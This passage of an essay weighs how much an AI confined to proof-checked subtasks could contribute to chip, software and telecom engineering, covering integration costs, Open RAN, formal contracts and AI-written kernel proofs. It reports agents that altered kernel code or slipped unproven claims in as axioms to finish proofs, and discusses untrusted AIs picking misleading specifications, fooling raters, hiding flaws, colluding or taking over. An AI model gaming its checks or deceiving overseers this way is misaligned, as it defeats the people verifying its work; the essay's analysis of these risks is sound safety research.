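| **Total** | **725** | **12%** | **87** | **49%** | **355** |

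For software, the low estimate includes only code whose behaviour follows directly from the chip's design, such as the routines that set its control registers. The high estimate adds most drivers and compilers, assuming that engineers can specify them using a formal description of the chip. Both estimates exclude the work of deciding what the software should offer its users and getting it working on customers' equipment.

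The low estimate for verification assumes that proofs replace many of the tests of single blocks but none of the tests of the whole chip, which is close to present practice. Wong and colleagues explain that today's proof tools run out of capacity on circuits that handle wide streams of data, so engineers use them on selected blocks and simulate the rest. The high estimate assumes that a powerful AI can find the missing proofs and extend them to the connections between blocks. The other 30% is spent on checking that the specifications are right and finding faults that no specification covers.

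"Everything else" includes architecture, and neither estimate assigns all of the architecture work to the AI. The low estimate covers part of the circuit design and layout. The high one covers nearly all of that work and some of the search for a good arrangement of blocks. Wong and colleagues report that companies already use AI for this search, because a simulator can score each arrangement for speed, power and area. The company would still have to decide how much speed to give up for lower power.

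The specification costs are guesses too. In the earlier example, the switch-chip team paid $1 million for a block that used to cost $8 million, so setting specification costs at 10% of the savings is optimistic but not absurd. The low case assumes that people have to rewrite many specifications after seeing what the AI produces from them.

These estimates are for IBS's imaginary company, which starts with no designs. A company that reuses or licenses most of its blocks has already made some of these savings. If the AI could save such a company nothing under "everything else", and the rest of the budget stayed the same, the range would fall to between 7% and 33%. A $10 million set of masks would take up a fifth of a start-up's total budget of $50 million before any certificate could help.

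On the other hand, the table leaves out the benefit of avoiding respins. If proofs prevented one respin that needed a full set of masks, they would save another $40 million. The time saved could be worth much more, since Wong and colleagues say a three-month delay to a leading AI chip can cost billions of dollars.

The assumption about software affects the result most. Raising the software share from 10% to 50%, with the rest of the low estimate unchanged, doubles the result from 12% to 24%.

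## Making parts work together in software and telecom networks

Even if every piece of a chip's software met its specification, a lot of work would remain, much of it integration.

Suppose the switch-chip team has proved that its lookup block always returns the right port within ten clock cycles, and that the next block sends each packet to the port that comes back. The next block's designers assumed that results arrive in the order they were requested, but the lookup block sometimes finishes an easy search before a harder one that began earlier. Two packets then leave through each other's ports, even though both proofs are sound.

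Neither specification mentions that assumption, so someone has to discover it and then build a small circuit that holds early answers until their turn. (Programmers call the software equivalent *glue code*.) The circuit takes up silicon and adds delay, so the team has to tune the chip again to reach its target speed. Until they find the cause, each group of designers has a proof that its own block is correct, so someone with authority over both groups has to decide who should change what.

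### Four parts that should have fitted together

Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe in *Architectural Mismatch* how their promising project at Carnegie Mellon University ran into this kind of trouble. They were building Aesop, a program that produces design tools for software architects. Aesop needed a database, a graphical interface, and ways for tools to call each other's functions and announce events.

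Good versions of all four already existed. The team chose OBST, a free database, and InterViews, a graphics toolkit from Stanford that came with a drawing framework called Unidraw. They chose Hewlett-Packard's SoftBench for events and MIG, a code generator from their own university, for calls between tools. All four were written in C or C++, had been used in several projects, and had source code available. The team expected to connect them in six months with one person-year of work, but it took two years and nearly five person-years.

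Even then the system was slow. Starting it took about three minutes, and saving a diagram of 20 objects took several minutes until the team tuned it. None of the parts was broken, and Garlan and colleagues traced almost all the trouble to *architectural mismatch*, which occurs when parts are built on conflicting assumptions about the system around them.

| Part | Built-in assumption | What the team had to do |
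|---|---|---|
| InterViews, SoftBench and MIG | This package runs the main loop that waits for events | Reverse-engineer and change InterViews' loop; give up on changing MIG's |
| Unidraw | Users change only top-level objects, never the objects inside them | Rebuild the hierarchy of objects from scratch |
| MIG and SoftBench | Tools exchange C data (MIG) or text (SoftBench), not references to database objects | Translate data on every database call, which slowed the system more than anything else |
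| OBST | Tools work independently and never cooperate on a change | Build a new transaction manager on top of the database |
| OBST, MIG and SoftBench | No other package is also generating code for the program | Run the generators in a strict order and recompile most of the system after small changes |

Certificates for the original parts would have changed little, because the parts already did what their makers advertised. An AI that could produce new parts to order would have helped more. Once the team understood that OBST blocked cooperating tools, for example, they could have ordered a database that didn't. But they learned most of what they needed from the parts only by trying to combine them, so they could not have specified it at the start.

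The case is weaker evidence about value than about effort. The team overran its estimate by a factor of five, but the article doesn't estimate how much effort Aesop would have taken without the four parts. Writing a database, a graphics toolkit and two communication systems from scratch could easily have taken more than five person-years. Reusing them may therefore have saved effort overall, even if integration took most of the team's time.

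Fourteen years later, in a second article also called *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) reviewed what had changed. They write that developers were by then reusing thousands of lines of code for every line they wrote. Many worked inside specialised frameworks, such as those for web applications, which fix the main assumptions in advance. Open-source communities had settled on common ways of building programs and had left a record of which packages work together. Browsers and virtual machines hid many of the differences between computers.

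Most teams still didn't document their architectural assumptions, and the common documentation languages didn't help tools detect conflicts. Developers who wanted to put a new interface around an old program still often had to rewrite almost all of it. A successful system could also become so dependent on one framework that moving it to another might take nearly as much effort as building it.

Still, a ratio of thousands to one is hard to reconcile with the idea that integration always cancels the benefit of finished parts. Integration became easier largely because framework designers had settled the main assumptions once, for everybody. That was architectural work, but a developer who uses a framework doesn't have to repeat it.

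### What connecting code costs

Barry Boehm and Chris Abts gathered data on these costs for COCOTS, a model that estimates the work of building systems from commercial software whose source code the buyer can't see. *Managing COTS Integration for High Integrity Systems* (Clark, 2003) describes the 20 projects behind the model. Eleven of them were safety-critical, and most of those were for American air traffic control.

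Excluding the programming of new functions, the average COCOTS project spent 37% of its effort on glue code, 26% on tailoring products through their settings, 24% on assessing products and 13% on coping with new versions. Glue code was slow to write. The median project produced about 100 lines of it per person-month, compared with about 270 lines of ordinary application code in a separate database of 161 projects. These figures are rough, since the standard deviation of glue code's share was 36 percentage points.

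An AI limited to certified subtasks could write much of the glue code once people knew what it had to do, and certificates might shorten the assessments. But when Clark ranked the 17 attributes that the safety-critical projects considered in choosing products, performance came first, compatibility with other components second, and correctness 11th. Buyers may have taken correctness for granted in mature products, and a specification can include performance, but compatibility with everything else in a system is harder to specify.

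Clark also saw early signs that upkeep grows faster than the number of products. Some teams used wrappers, layers of glue code that hide a product from the rest of the system, so they could later "replace a product without damage".

NASA has a larger data set on adapted components. Selby (2005), in *Enabling reuse-based software development of large-scale systems*, studied 2,954 modules from 25 NASA systems. On average, 32% of a project's software came from earlier systems, with or without changes. Selby (2008), in *Systems and Software Design Principles for Large-Scale Mission-Critical Embedded Products*, gives the average number of faults in each group.

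| Origin of module | Number of modules | Faults per module |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1,629 | 1.28 |
| Reused, at least 25% revised | 205 | 1.18 |
| Reused, less than 25% revised | 300 | 0.58 |
| Reused unchanged | 820 | 0.02 |

The unchanged modules had hardly any faults, but they were also small and made few calls to other modules in the system. Programmers had probably picked the modules that were easiest to reuse, so the table overstates how much reuse would reduce faults in a typical module.

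The University of Southern California's manual for COCOMO II, a related cost model, gives costs from Selby's earlier analysis of the same number of NASA modules. An unchanged module cost about 5% as much as a new one, because someone still had to find it, judge it and fit it in. The manual also plots points at 55%, 70% and 100%. If these match Selby's other three groups, as seems likely, revising less than a quarter of a module cost more than half as much as writing a new one.

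One reason is that programmers have to understand old code before they can change it. Another is the number of interfaces they have to recheck. According to *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, changing k of a system's m modules requires this many checks:

*N = k(m − k) + k(k − 1)/2*

In a system of ten modules, changing two means checking 17 of the 45 possible connections, and changing five means checking 35.

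An AI that writes modules to order could spare engineers the work of understanding old code. If a module doesn't fit, the team can change the specification and get a new module with a new proof. But someone still has to check every module that relies on the changed part of the specification.

Highly connected components cause the most problems. In a sample of 5,469 components from 23 NASA systems, Selby found an average of 1.52 faults per component in the most connected fifth and 0.19 in the least connected fifth, an eightfold difference. Some of that gap is due to size, since large components tend to have more connections. After adjusting for size, the most connected fifth was still 1.7 to 4 times worse on faults, fault correction effort and development effort.

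### Mobile networks from several suppliers

Open RAN tests the same question with billions of dollars at stake. A mobile phone mast carries *radio units*, which send and receive signals. A *baseband unit* converts the signals to and from data and schedules when each phone may transmit. Together they form the radio access network, or RAN. Operators have traditionally bought both kinds of unit for a given mast from one company, because each company used its own private interface between them. Open RAN replaces the private interface with a published one, so an operator can connect one company's radio units to another's baseband unit.

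Supporters hoped that competition would make equipment cheaper, but an operator gains only if the saving exceeds the cost of the extra integration. Suppose an operator with 20,000 sites can save $5,000 on each, or $100 million in total, by buying radios from a cheaper supplier. If it uses three makes of baseband and four makes of radio, it has 12 combinations to test. At $1 million per combination for each software release, with two releases a year, testing costs $120 million over five years, which is more than the saving. With one make of baseband and two of radio, testing costs only $20 million. An operator with 2,000 sites would save $10 million on radios and would lose money in both cases.

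Rakuten Mobile, which launched a multi-vendor network in Japan in 2020, has claimed savings of about 40% on the cost of building it. However, Rakuten had no conventional network of its own for comparison, and a sister company sells the technology. Operators seldom publish integration costs separately, so outsiders can't work out the net saving.

Rakuten has kept adding suppliers. *Top vRAN and Cloud RAN Vendors in 2026* (Shabeer, 2026) reports that Rakuten finished a commercial deployment of compact radios from 1Finity, a Fujitsu company, in May 2026. Fierce Network's *Despite 2025 turbulence, open RAN poised for a 2026 surge* reports that the company has also chosen the American firm Airspan to supply radios across its Japanese network.

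The closure of Dish's network, the best-known American network of this kind, is weak evidence about the cost of integration. A headline in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) links the closure to a stall in multi-vendor Open RAN and says it left the software supplier Mavenir "in the lurch". But Dish had few mobile customers, and its owner EchoStar agreed to sell much of its spectrum in 2025 under pressure from the US regulator.

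AT&T instead announced a five-year, $14 billion agreement with Ericsson in December 2023. Computer Weekly's *AT&T unveils Open RAN call milestone* reports that AT&T is replacing Nokia's radios with Ericsson's, and *AT&T Advances Open RAN Readiness* (Soni, 2026) reports that it had replaced more than half of them by March 2026. More than half of its traffic ran on "open-capable" hardware, which supports the published interface even if Ericsson made the equipment at both ends. Fierce Network's *AT&T marks latest open RAN achievement with Ericsson, 1Finity* gives AT&T's target as 70% of wireless traffic by the end of 2026.

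AT&T has also placed a call on its commercial network using Ericsson basebands with 1Finity radios. Under the option model, AT&T has bought the right to mix suppliers later, while relying mainly on one company to make the network work now.

Other operators have made a similar choice. In Analysys Mason's *Open Network Index* (2026), which covers 50 large operators, 24% had adopted Open RAN from a single supplier, up from 16% in 2025. The share with multi-vendor Open RAN stayed at 8%. RCR Wireless News' *Dell’Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand* (2026) reports that the market research firm Dell'Oro now expects multi-vendor networks to have less than 5% of the market by 2030, down from an earlier forecast of 5–10%. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*, the five largest suppliers held 96% of the market in the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than the year before.

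ISE Magazine's *Open RAN Shifts Toward Interface Standardization as Multi-Vendor RAN Remains Subdued* (2026) quotes Dell'Oro's Stefan Pongratz as saying that Open RAN is increasingly about "interface standardization rather than supplier diversification". Blackman (2026), in *Tuesday (telco diary)*, attributes the change to operators weighing interoperability against integration costs, complexity and performance.

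These choices suggest that operators value having one company responsible for the whole. If finished parts and a published interface were enough, more operators would have mixed suppliers by now. But large suppliers can also offer discounts and long records of reliability, which have little to do with integration. Sometimes the components themselves are the obstacle. RCR Wireless News reports that cloud RAN, which runs the baseband software on general-purpose servers, is spreading slowly because it doesn't yet match purpose-built equipment on performance, power and cost. An AI that could produce faster signal-processing code, with a proof that it is correct, would help with that.

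Certificates would help less with compatibility. The Open RAN specifications leave many features optional, so two compliant products can support different ones. Somebody has to choose a common set and persuade both suppliers to build it, which a determined operator can do. Telecompaper's *NTT Docomo begins commercial multi-vendor Open RAN deployment with Nokia* reports that Docomo, a Japanese operator, now runs Nokia basebands with other companies' radios in commercial service.

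### How the internet grew without an integrator

The internet also joins equipment from many companies through published interfaces, but no single company had to make it work. Its central interface is the Internet Protocol (IP), whose 1981 version is still in wide use. IP requires a network only to read each packet's address and try to move the packet closer to its destination. The network may lose packets, duplicate them or deliver them in the wrong order, and the computers at either end handle these errors.

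In January 1983, a few hundred computers on the ARPANET, an American research network, switched to IP and its companion protocol TCP. Billions of devices use IP now. Companies replaced telephone lines with optical fibre and added Wi-Fi and mobile links without redesigning email. Programmers created the web and video calls without needing permission from the cable owners.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, explains why such a division works. The *end-to-end argument* is that a network shouldn't try to provide a function that only the programs at the ends of a connection can perform completely, except perhaps to improve performance. The paper's main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network delivers every bit perfectly, a disk or a memory chip could still damage the file, so the receiving program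 has to check the stored copy against the original anyway. That check also catches the network's errors, so the network only has to be reliable enough that retries are rare.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which the gateways between local networks checked every packet for errors on each hop. Programmers assumed that this made file transfers reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its memory, after one check and before the next. It did so about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted the source code of an operating system. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts. The checks on each hop missed the fault, which only a check of the whole transfer would have revealed.

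Following the argument keeps the shared interface small. A network engineer doesn't need to know what a video call is, and someone writing a video program doesn't need to know whether the packets travel by fibre or radio. This leaves few assumptions that could conflict. The switch chip's lookup block can have a short specification only because IP requires so little of it.

In October 1986 an integration problem severely slowed parts of the internet. Computers responded to lost packets by sending more, which caused further losses. Van Jacobson, who helped to fix the problem, measured a drop from 32,000 bits per second to 40 on one short route in California. New software made the computers at the ends send more slowly when packets went missing, and the network between them did not have to change.

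Changing IP itself has been much harder. Engineers published IPv6, a successor with more addresses, in 1995, but three decades later many networks still have to support both versions.

For a system like the internet, the premise that most engineering value lies in architecture and integration looks wrong if we measure value by the gain from better parts. A small group settled the main interfaces early, and forty years of faster links, routers and computers then made the network far more useful without a new architecture. An AI that did only certified subtasks could have supplied many of those improvements, but not the idea of the web, because that came from someone who chose a new problem to solve. The history is therefore stronger evidence for the value of parts than for leaving out subtask selection.

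### When integration is expensive

Integration takes the most work where interfaces are new, because nobody has yet run into the assumptions missing from the specifications. Aesop's designers ran into five sets of conflicts in one project, while later web developers could use combinations that others had already tried. An AI that delivered certified parts overnight might let a team assemble a rough version of the whole system in the first weeks of a project, when conflicts are still easy to fix.

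The cost also rises with the number of interfaces. An AI could write adapters for hundreds of them, but people would still have to decide what each adapter should do. When several parts come from different suppliers, a new release of any one can require testing all the combinations again.

Where performance is critical, an adapter between two parts may add too much delay. IP tolerates delays and lost packets, so engineers can add equipment between two computers without breaking the connection. But a 5G base station schedules transmissions in slots of a millisecond or less, and its radio and baseband have to meet that timing. It is often better to redesign the parts on both sides of the interface. Cheap certified parts would make this easier if one company controlled both sides.

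That is less likely when companies have competing commercial interests in the interface. No company owned the Internet Protocol or lost sales when a rival adopted it. But a company that sells both radios and basebands has little reason to help a competitor's radio work well with its own baseband. Certificates wouldn't change that incentive, though they would make it harder for either supplier to blame a fault on the other's failure to follow the standard.

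The switch-chip team is in a better position than a mobile operator. Its chip's external connections use Ethernet, IP and PCIe, which are all old standards. The format that blocks inside the chip use to pass packets may be new, and any delay there slows every packet, but the team controls most of those blocks. If two of them don't work together, the team can order new versions of both.

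## Whether architecture and integration can be checked

Ordering new versions of two blocks helps only once the team knows that the old ones don't fit. In the out-of-order lookups example, both blocks came with sound proofs but still didn't fit together. The sceptics' second premise is that architecture, subtask selection and integration admit no certificate, so teams will keep finding such faults slowly. The premise is right about some of this work. For much of the rest, whether it holds depends on how people pose the problem and how strong a check they need.

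### Four grades of checking

The strongest check is a *proof*, which covers every case that the specification describes.

The next kind of check is a *test*, which can be exhaustive or statistical. An exhaustive test tries every case, which is feasible for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers because there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs. Larger circuits have too many cases, so a statistical test tries a sample. If n tests chosen at random all succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A million successful lookups therefore put the rate below about three per million, but at that rate a chip that handles eight billion packets a second could still misdirect up to 24,000 of them each second. Sampling is also poor protection against a hostile designer, who could plant a fault that appears for only one of the 2¹²⁸ IPv6 addresses, which a random test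 would almost certainly miss.

A *trial in use* means using the finished thing in its real setting and watching what happens. Clinical trials are the most careful kind. Trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to specify, but they come late and cost a lot. Where no trial is possible in time, people rely on *expert judgement*.

| Decision | Strongest check usually available | What can still go wrong |
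|---|---|---|
| Whether two blocks follow the same interface rules | Proof | Nobody wrote down one of the rules |
| Which arrangement of blocks is fastest for its area | Test in a simulator | The simulator is inaccurate |
| How much memory waiting packets need | Test on recorded traffic | Customers' traffic changes |
| Whether the chip works with customers' equipment | Trial in use | Some customers own equipment that nobody tried |
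| Whether blocking a certain protein helps patients | Trial in use | Rare side effects appear later |
| Where to draw the boundaries between modules | Expert judgement | Modules interact in unexpected ways |
| Which chip to build | Expert judgement | Buyers want something else |

A decision can move up the scale if people pose it differently. Finding "a good arrangement of blocks" calls for judgement, but finding "an arrangement smaller than 400 square millimetres that this simulator scores at under 3 microseconds on these 50 traffic recordings" is a certified subtask, because anyone can rerun the simulator. So the second premise is false if it means that no architectural work can have a certificate. But a powerful AI will find designs that suit the simulator, including its errors. Drug companies have the same problem when a molecule scores well on a test that predicts little about patients.

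### Contracts between parts

Some integration can also have a certificate if engineers write a *contract* for each part. A contract pairs an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee that the part meets whenever the assumption holds. Proving a property of the whole system then takes three steps.

1. Prove that each part keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.
2. Prove that each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees, together with stated assumptions about the outside world.
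3. Prove that the guarantees together imply the system's specification.

If two parts rely on each other, step 2 can become circular, because each part is shown to behave only as long as the other does. Engineers can avoid this by proving that each part keeps its guarantee for one clock tick longer than the other has kept its own. If both start correct, neither can be the first to fail.

Suppose the switch chip must forward every packet within 3 microseconds. The lookup block guarantees a result within 1 microsecond. The packet then joins a queue for its port, which guarantees to send it within another 2 microseconds if traffic is bounded. Traffic is bounded if at most *b + rt* packets join the queue in any period of *t* microseconds, where *b* is the largest sudden burst and *r* is the steady rate. If the port sends *c* packets per microsecond, and *c* is at least *r*, no packet waits longer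 than *b/c* microseconds. A port that sends 100 packets per microsecond can therefore clear a burst of 200 in 2 microseconds.

Adding 1 and 2 is valid only if the bound holds where packets join the queue, and the outside world determines only how they enter the chip. Some lookups take longer than others, so packets that entered the chip at different times can reach the queue together. Those that join the queue during *t* microseconds must have entered the chip during a period of *t* + 1 microseconds. If at most 120 + 80*t* packets for one port enter the chip in *t* microseconds, then at most 120 + 80(*t* + 1), or 200 + 80*t*, join its queue. The queue can just handle that many, so the total of 3 microseconds holds. If the team had allowed bursts of 200 into the chip, a burst of 280 could have reached the queue, and the proof in step 2 would have failed before the team built anything.

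Contracts would have exposed the out-of-order lookups too. Anyone trying to prove that every packet leaves by the right port would have had to assume that lookup results arrive in order, and would then have found that the lookup block doesn't guarantee it. But this works only if someone specifies what the whole chip should do.

The proof of 3 microseconds assumes that traffic stays within the bound, but in a data centre, hundreds of servers may answer the same request at once and send everything to one port. The team could guarantee the bound by adding a circuit that discards packets above the limit, much as Wang and colleagues met their firewall's condition by injecting extra packets. Someone would then have to decide whether customers can accept the losses. The proof also counts time in clock ticks, so the delay could exceed 3 microseconds if the chip overheats and has to slow its clock.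 Engineers can check for overheating with simulations and prototypes, though with less certainty than a proof gives. No proof can establish that customers need 3 microseconds, and a slower chip might be cheaper.

### What such proofs have cost and covered

Before AI could write proofs, verifying a whole system took an enormous amount of work. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware for all the others. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code met a formal specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The team had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct, although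 later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied what happens when such assumptions are wrong. In 2017 they examined three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers at once, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

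Software that AI has written and verified shows the same pattern. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved much of it correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing it with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had never verified, and a serious memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

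One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method, but the example shows how easily a reasonable-looking specification can leave out a product's purpose.

Both sides can cite these findings. The bugs were in the specifications or at the interfaces between verified code and everything else, and sceptics say that this is where the hard work lies. But the verified code itself had none of these bugs, and most of the connecting code was ordinary software that nobody had yet tried to prove correct. A better test is whether verification can be extended to the connecting code.

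### How far AI has moved the boundary

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how the two researchers verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching, by directing AI agents that wrote proofs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has 1.6 million. The work took them 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6. An exact comparison with seL4, an earlier verified kernel, isn't possible because the kernels and theorems differ, but the result suggests that the labour needed to verify a kernel has fallen from decades to months.

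Their main theorem certifies integration. It states, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. For that to be true, the kernel, the command shell and the echo program have to work together, on several processor cores at once and after power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich organised the proof as a set of contracts. Each function has its own specification and proof, and a "link" file checks that the proof's assumptions about the functions it calls match their specifications. Mistakes in the inner specifications did little harm, because the final theorem couldn't be proved until they were fixed.

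The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't show that it will ever print anything, and it doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. It also depends on a mathematical model of the hardware, which the researchers checked by comparing its behaviour with that of an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. The proof therefore rests partly on ordinary tests.

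Even experts can miss a flaw in a theorem's statement. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about crashes was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. On other occasions, an agent that couldn't complete a proof altered the kernel's code or added the missing claim as an axiom. Automatic reports and restrictions on what agents could change caught both. A gate for an untrusted AI would need the same protections.

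The agents were much worse at architecture than at proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found them "not at all good at" introducing suitable abstractions. When verifying the file system, for instance, the agents wrote every specification in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the proofs became unmanageable. The agents could finish once the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Several times an agent produced new lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal, and the researchers threw the work away and restarted with clearer instructions.

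But this weakness comes from the agents of 2026 and isn't inherent in certification. The layers inside a verified kernel need no certificates of their own. Badly chosen layers make the proof harder or make it fail, but if the proof succeeds, users can rely on the final theorem however the AI arranged the layers. A better AI could therefore design the whole interior of a system without anyone having to judge its architecture. The larger the system people can specify as a whole, the more of its architecture falls inside a single certified subtask.

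*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects in which the modules, interfaces and 2,705 specifications were already fixed, and the agents had to write the code and the proofs. The best agent met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects within the 90-minute limit. The agents failed most often, 47.1% of the time, on global properties, such as a guarantee that an output accounts for every relevant input. Crossing from one module to another did not cause most of the difficulty.

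In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct but less efficient. The simpler algorithms still met their specifications, because the specifications didn't cover efficiency. Engineers who care about speed can add it to the specification, but they have to remember to do so.

Proof is becoming routine for AI where people have already written the specifications. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an AI agent all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel, and the agent proved them all in about 380 hours of model time. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof language, quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptography library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

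AI can also write the specifications. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), agents start from a requirement in plain language and produce the program, the formal specification and the proof. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that agents studied three existing programs, decided what to specify and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work, finding real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This is useful if the AI is trying to help. An untrusted AI could choose a specification that sounds right but allows a harmful program, and nobody has a proof that a formal specification matches a plain-language requirement.

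### Wentworth and Christiano on recognising good work

If people still have to judge specifications and plans, a lot depends on how well they can do it. Christiano and John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, have argued about this for years.

Christiano holds that recognising good work is usually much easier than producing it. Someone who could never have discovered quantum mechanics can see that it explains the evidence, and testing a graphics chip is far easier than building one. If work is too obscure to check, the buyer can refuse it and ask for a clearer version. Flaws may be hard to find, but they are usually easy to confirm once a critic has pointed them out.

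Wentworth replies that this holds mainly for the qualities people already know how to check. A buyer can tell at once that a chair holds their weight, but may get a sore neck months later without realising that the height of the desk is to blame. In many fields, the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and a buyer without the expertise to do the work often doesn't know what to ask either. Wentworth thinks formal proof doesn't solve this problem, because specifying exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. The fact that we rarely see flaws too subtle to confirm isn't reassuring either, since we would mostly fail to notice them.

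Stating the final theorem was a tiny part of the work in the xv6 project, which produced 1.6 million lines of proof. This counts against Wentworth's point about specifications. But xv6 behaves like a traditional Unix system, and people had already spent decades settling what such a system should do. For a new kind of product, working out the specification may well be most of the job.

Choosing an architecture gives each of them some support. The best-of-n formula used for drug candidates shows that even mediocre judges can be valuable. Suppose the possible architectures for a switch chip differ in value with a standard deviation of $20 million, and experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true value. If the experts pick their favourite of ten proposals, their expected gain over a random pick is 0.5 × 1.54 × $20 million, or about $15 million, even if they couldn't have invented any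 of the ten themselves.

Relying on the experts' ratings assumes that whoever wrote the proposals was not trying to fool them. An AI that knew what the experts looked for could make all ten proposals look excellent, whatever their real value. The ratings would then be useless, or misleading if the AI preferred bad designs.

Experts can also fail without anyone deceiving them. When Kasper's engineers dismissed Canon's aligner as a copy, they recognised the components but didn't think to ask how they worked together. This illustrates Wentworth's point. Christiano could answer that a critic who understood the difference might have explained it in a few minutes, and that measuring both machines would probably have settled the matter.

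Some criticism can have a certificate. "Find a sequence of packets that makes this design send one to the wrong port" is a certified subtask, because the team can replay the sequence in a simulator. An AI limited to certified subtasks could therefore criticize an architecture without recommending one. Ye and colleagues similarly let AI agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, and so found several errors that human reviewers had missed.

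A critic's report that it found no fault is much weaker evidence than a fault that can be replayed in a simulator, because an untrusted critic might not report what it finds. The team can ask for a proof that no sequence of packets triggers a fault, but only for faults it can describe. A simulator cannot show, for example, that customers will find one of the chip's features confusing.

### Letting AIs propose the plan

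In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes relying on many AI critics instead of demanding certificates. The model is meant for large projects, such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. People state a goal, and several AI systems propose different plans. Other AI systems compare and criticise the plans, and people use the results to choose one. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while others monitor the results. Any of these systems can be as capable as its developers can make it. Safety is supposed to come from keeping the roles apart, so that no single system can form a secret plan and act on it.

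One AI might propose a switch chip with a large memory for waiting packets, and another might propose one with a small memory and faster links. A third might point out that the first design will overheat. An AI limited to certified subtasks could not give the team this kind of help.

The xv6 project offers some evidence that this kind of criticism works. One agent had spent about two days revising a design without success. The researchers brought in a second agent to review its attempts, then a third, and the three passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours. Each round exposed problems that none of them had found alone. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. However, a proof checker confirmed that result, and a company choosing which chip to build has no comparable check.

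Extra critics help less when they make the same mistakes. If each of five critics has a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, there is only a 0.03% chance that all five miss it. But if they share a blind spot that hides 10% of flaws, they will miss at least 10% no matter how many critics like them are added. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they might also cooperate to hide a flaw. One reader of Drexler's post objected that even well-behaved systems could form a badly behaved whole, for instance if all of them were under pressure to win larger budgets. Another answered that systems that don't know each other can't safely tell a lie that the others might expose.

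In the Arbital dialogue, Bob would not let the box suggest theorems, and he would reject this whole arrangement for the same reason. He particularly fears that a framework for designing AI would contain a subtle trick that eventually lets the box take over. This could happen even if the proof attached to the framework were valid, because the danger would come from people adopting the framework because an untrusted system presented it to them.

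The force of this objection depends on how much freedom the AI has. If people write eight architectures themselves and ask the AI to pick one, its answer carries three bits of information. A 10,000-word design document carries many thousands, which leaves far more room to hide something. People can also remove nearly all of the AI's freedom by defining a family of designs, such as every combination of ten block sizes, and asking for the best one with a proof that no other member scores higher. The AI can then choose only between tied designs. But it also can't suggest a design outside the family, where the best ones may be.

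### What can leave the uncertified remainder

Integration work can shrink most where it consists of making sure that parts agree with each other, and where one team controls both sides and can specify the whole. Contracts already cover this for small systems, and AI has made the proofs practical. AI also makes late changes easier. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. Architecture work can shrink in the same way where people can specify the finished system or agree on how to score designs, because AI can then design the internal structure itself.

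Writing specifications can become easier even if it never becomes a certified subtask. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave an agent a rough specification that they expected to be wrong, to learn from where the proof failed. This helps people discover what they forgot to specify when the omission blocks a proof, but omitting a requirement for speed or ease of use usually doesn't block one.

Architecture and integration will remain harder to check in physical products than in software. *Systems Engineering and the META Program* describes an attempt by DARPA, the American military's research agency, to design vehicles five times faster than usual. Engineers were to assemble designs from a library of trusted component models and verify the designs before building anything. In a simulation of one project, the method was 4.4 times as fast as the original development. The wider programme seems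 to have ended without producing a vehicle, though perhaps not because of the limits of verification. A proof about a vehicle is only as good as the models of its parts, and heat, vibration and wear are hard to model completely, so engineers still need tests and prototypes to find what the models miss.

Choosing which subtasks to do is the uncheckable part of engineering that AI shrinks least. An AI can prove that a chip meets its specification, but not that a company should build that chip. A proof that two products follow a standard doesn't give a mobile operator's suppliers a reason to cooperate. People making these decisions can get more options, better simulations and sharper criticism, but they still have to choose before they know whether the choice is right.

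## How much a certified-subtasks-only AI would add

The sceptics' third premise is that architecture, subtask selection and integration stay about as slow and costly no matter how many certified parts are available. Even if that is true, the AI may add a lot, because the gain also depends on how much the parts used to cost.

### When part of the work becomes free

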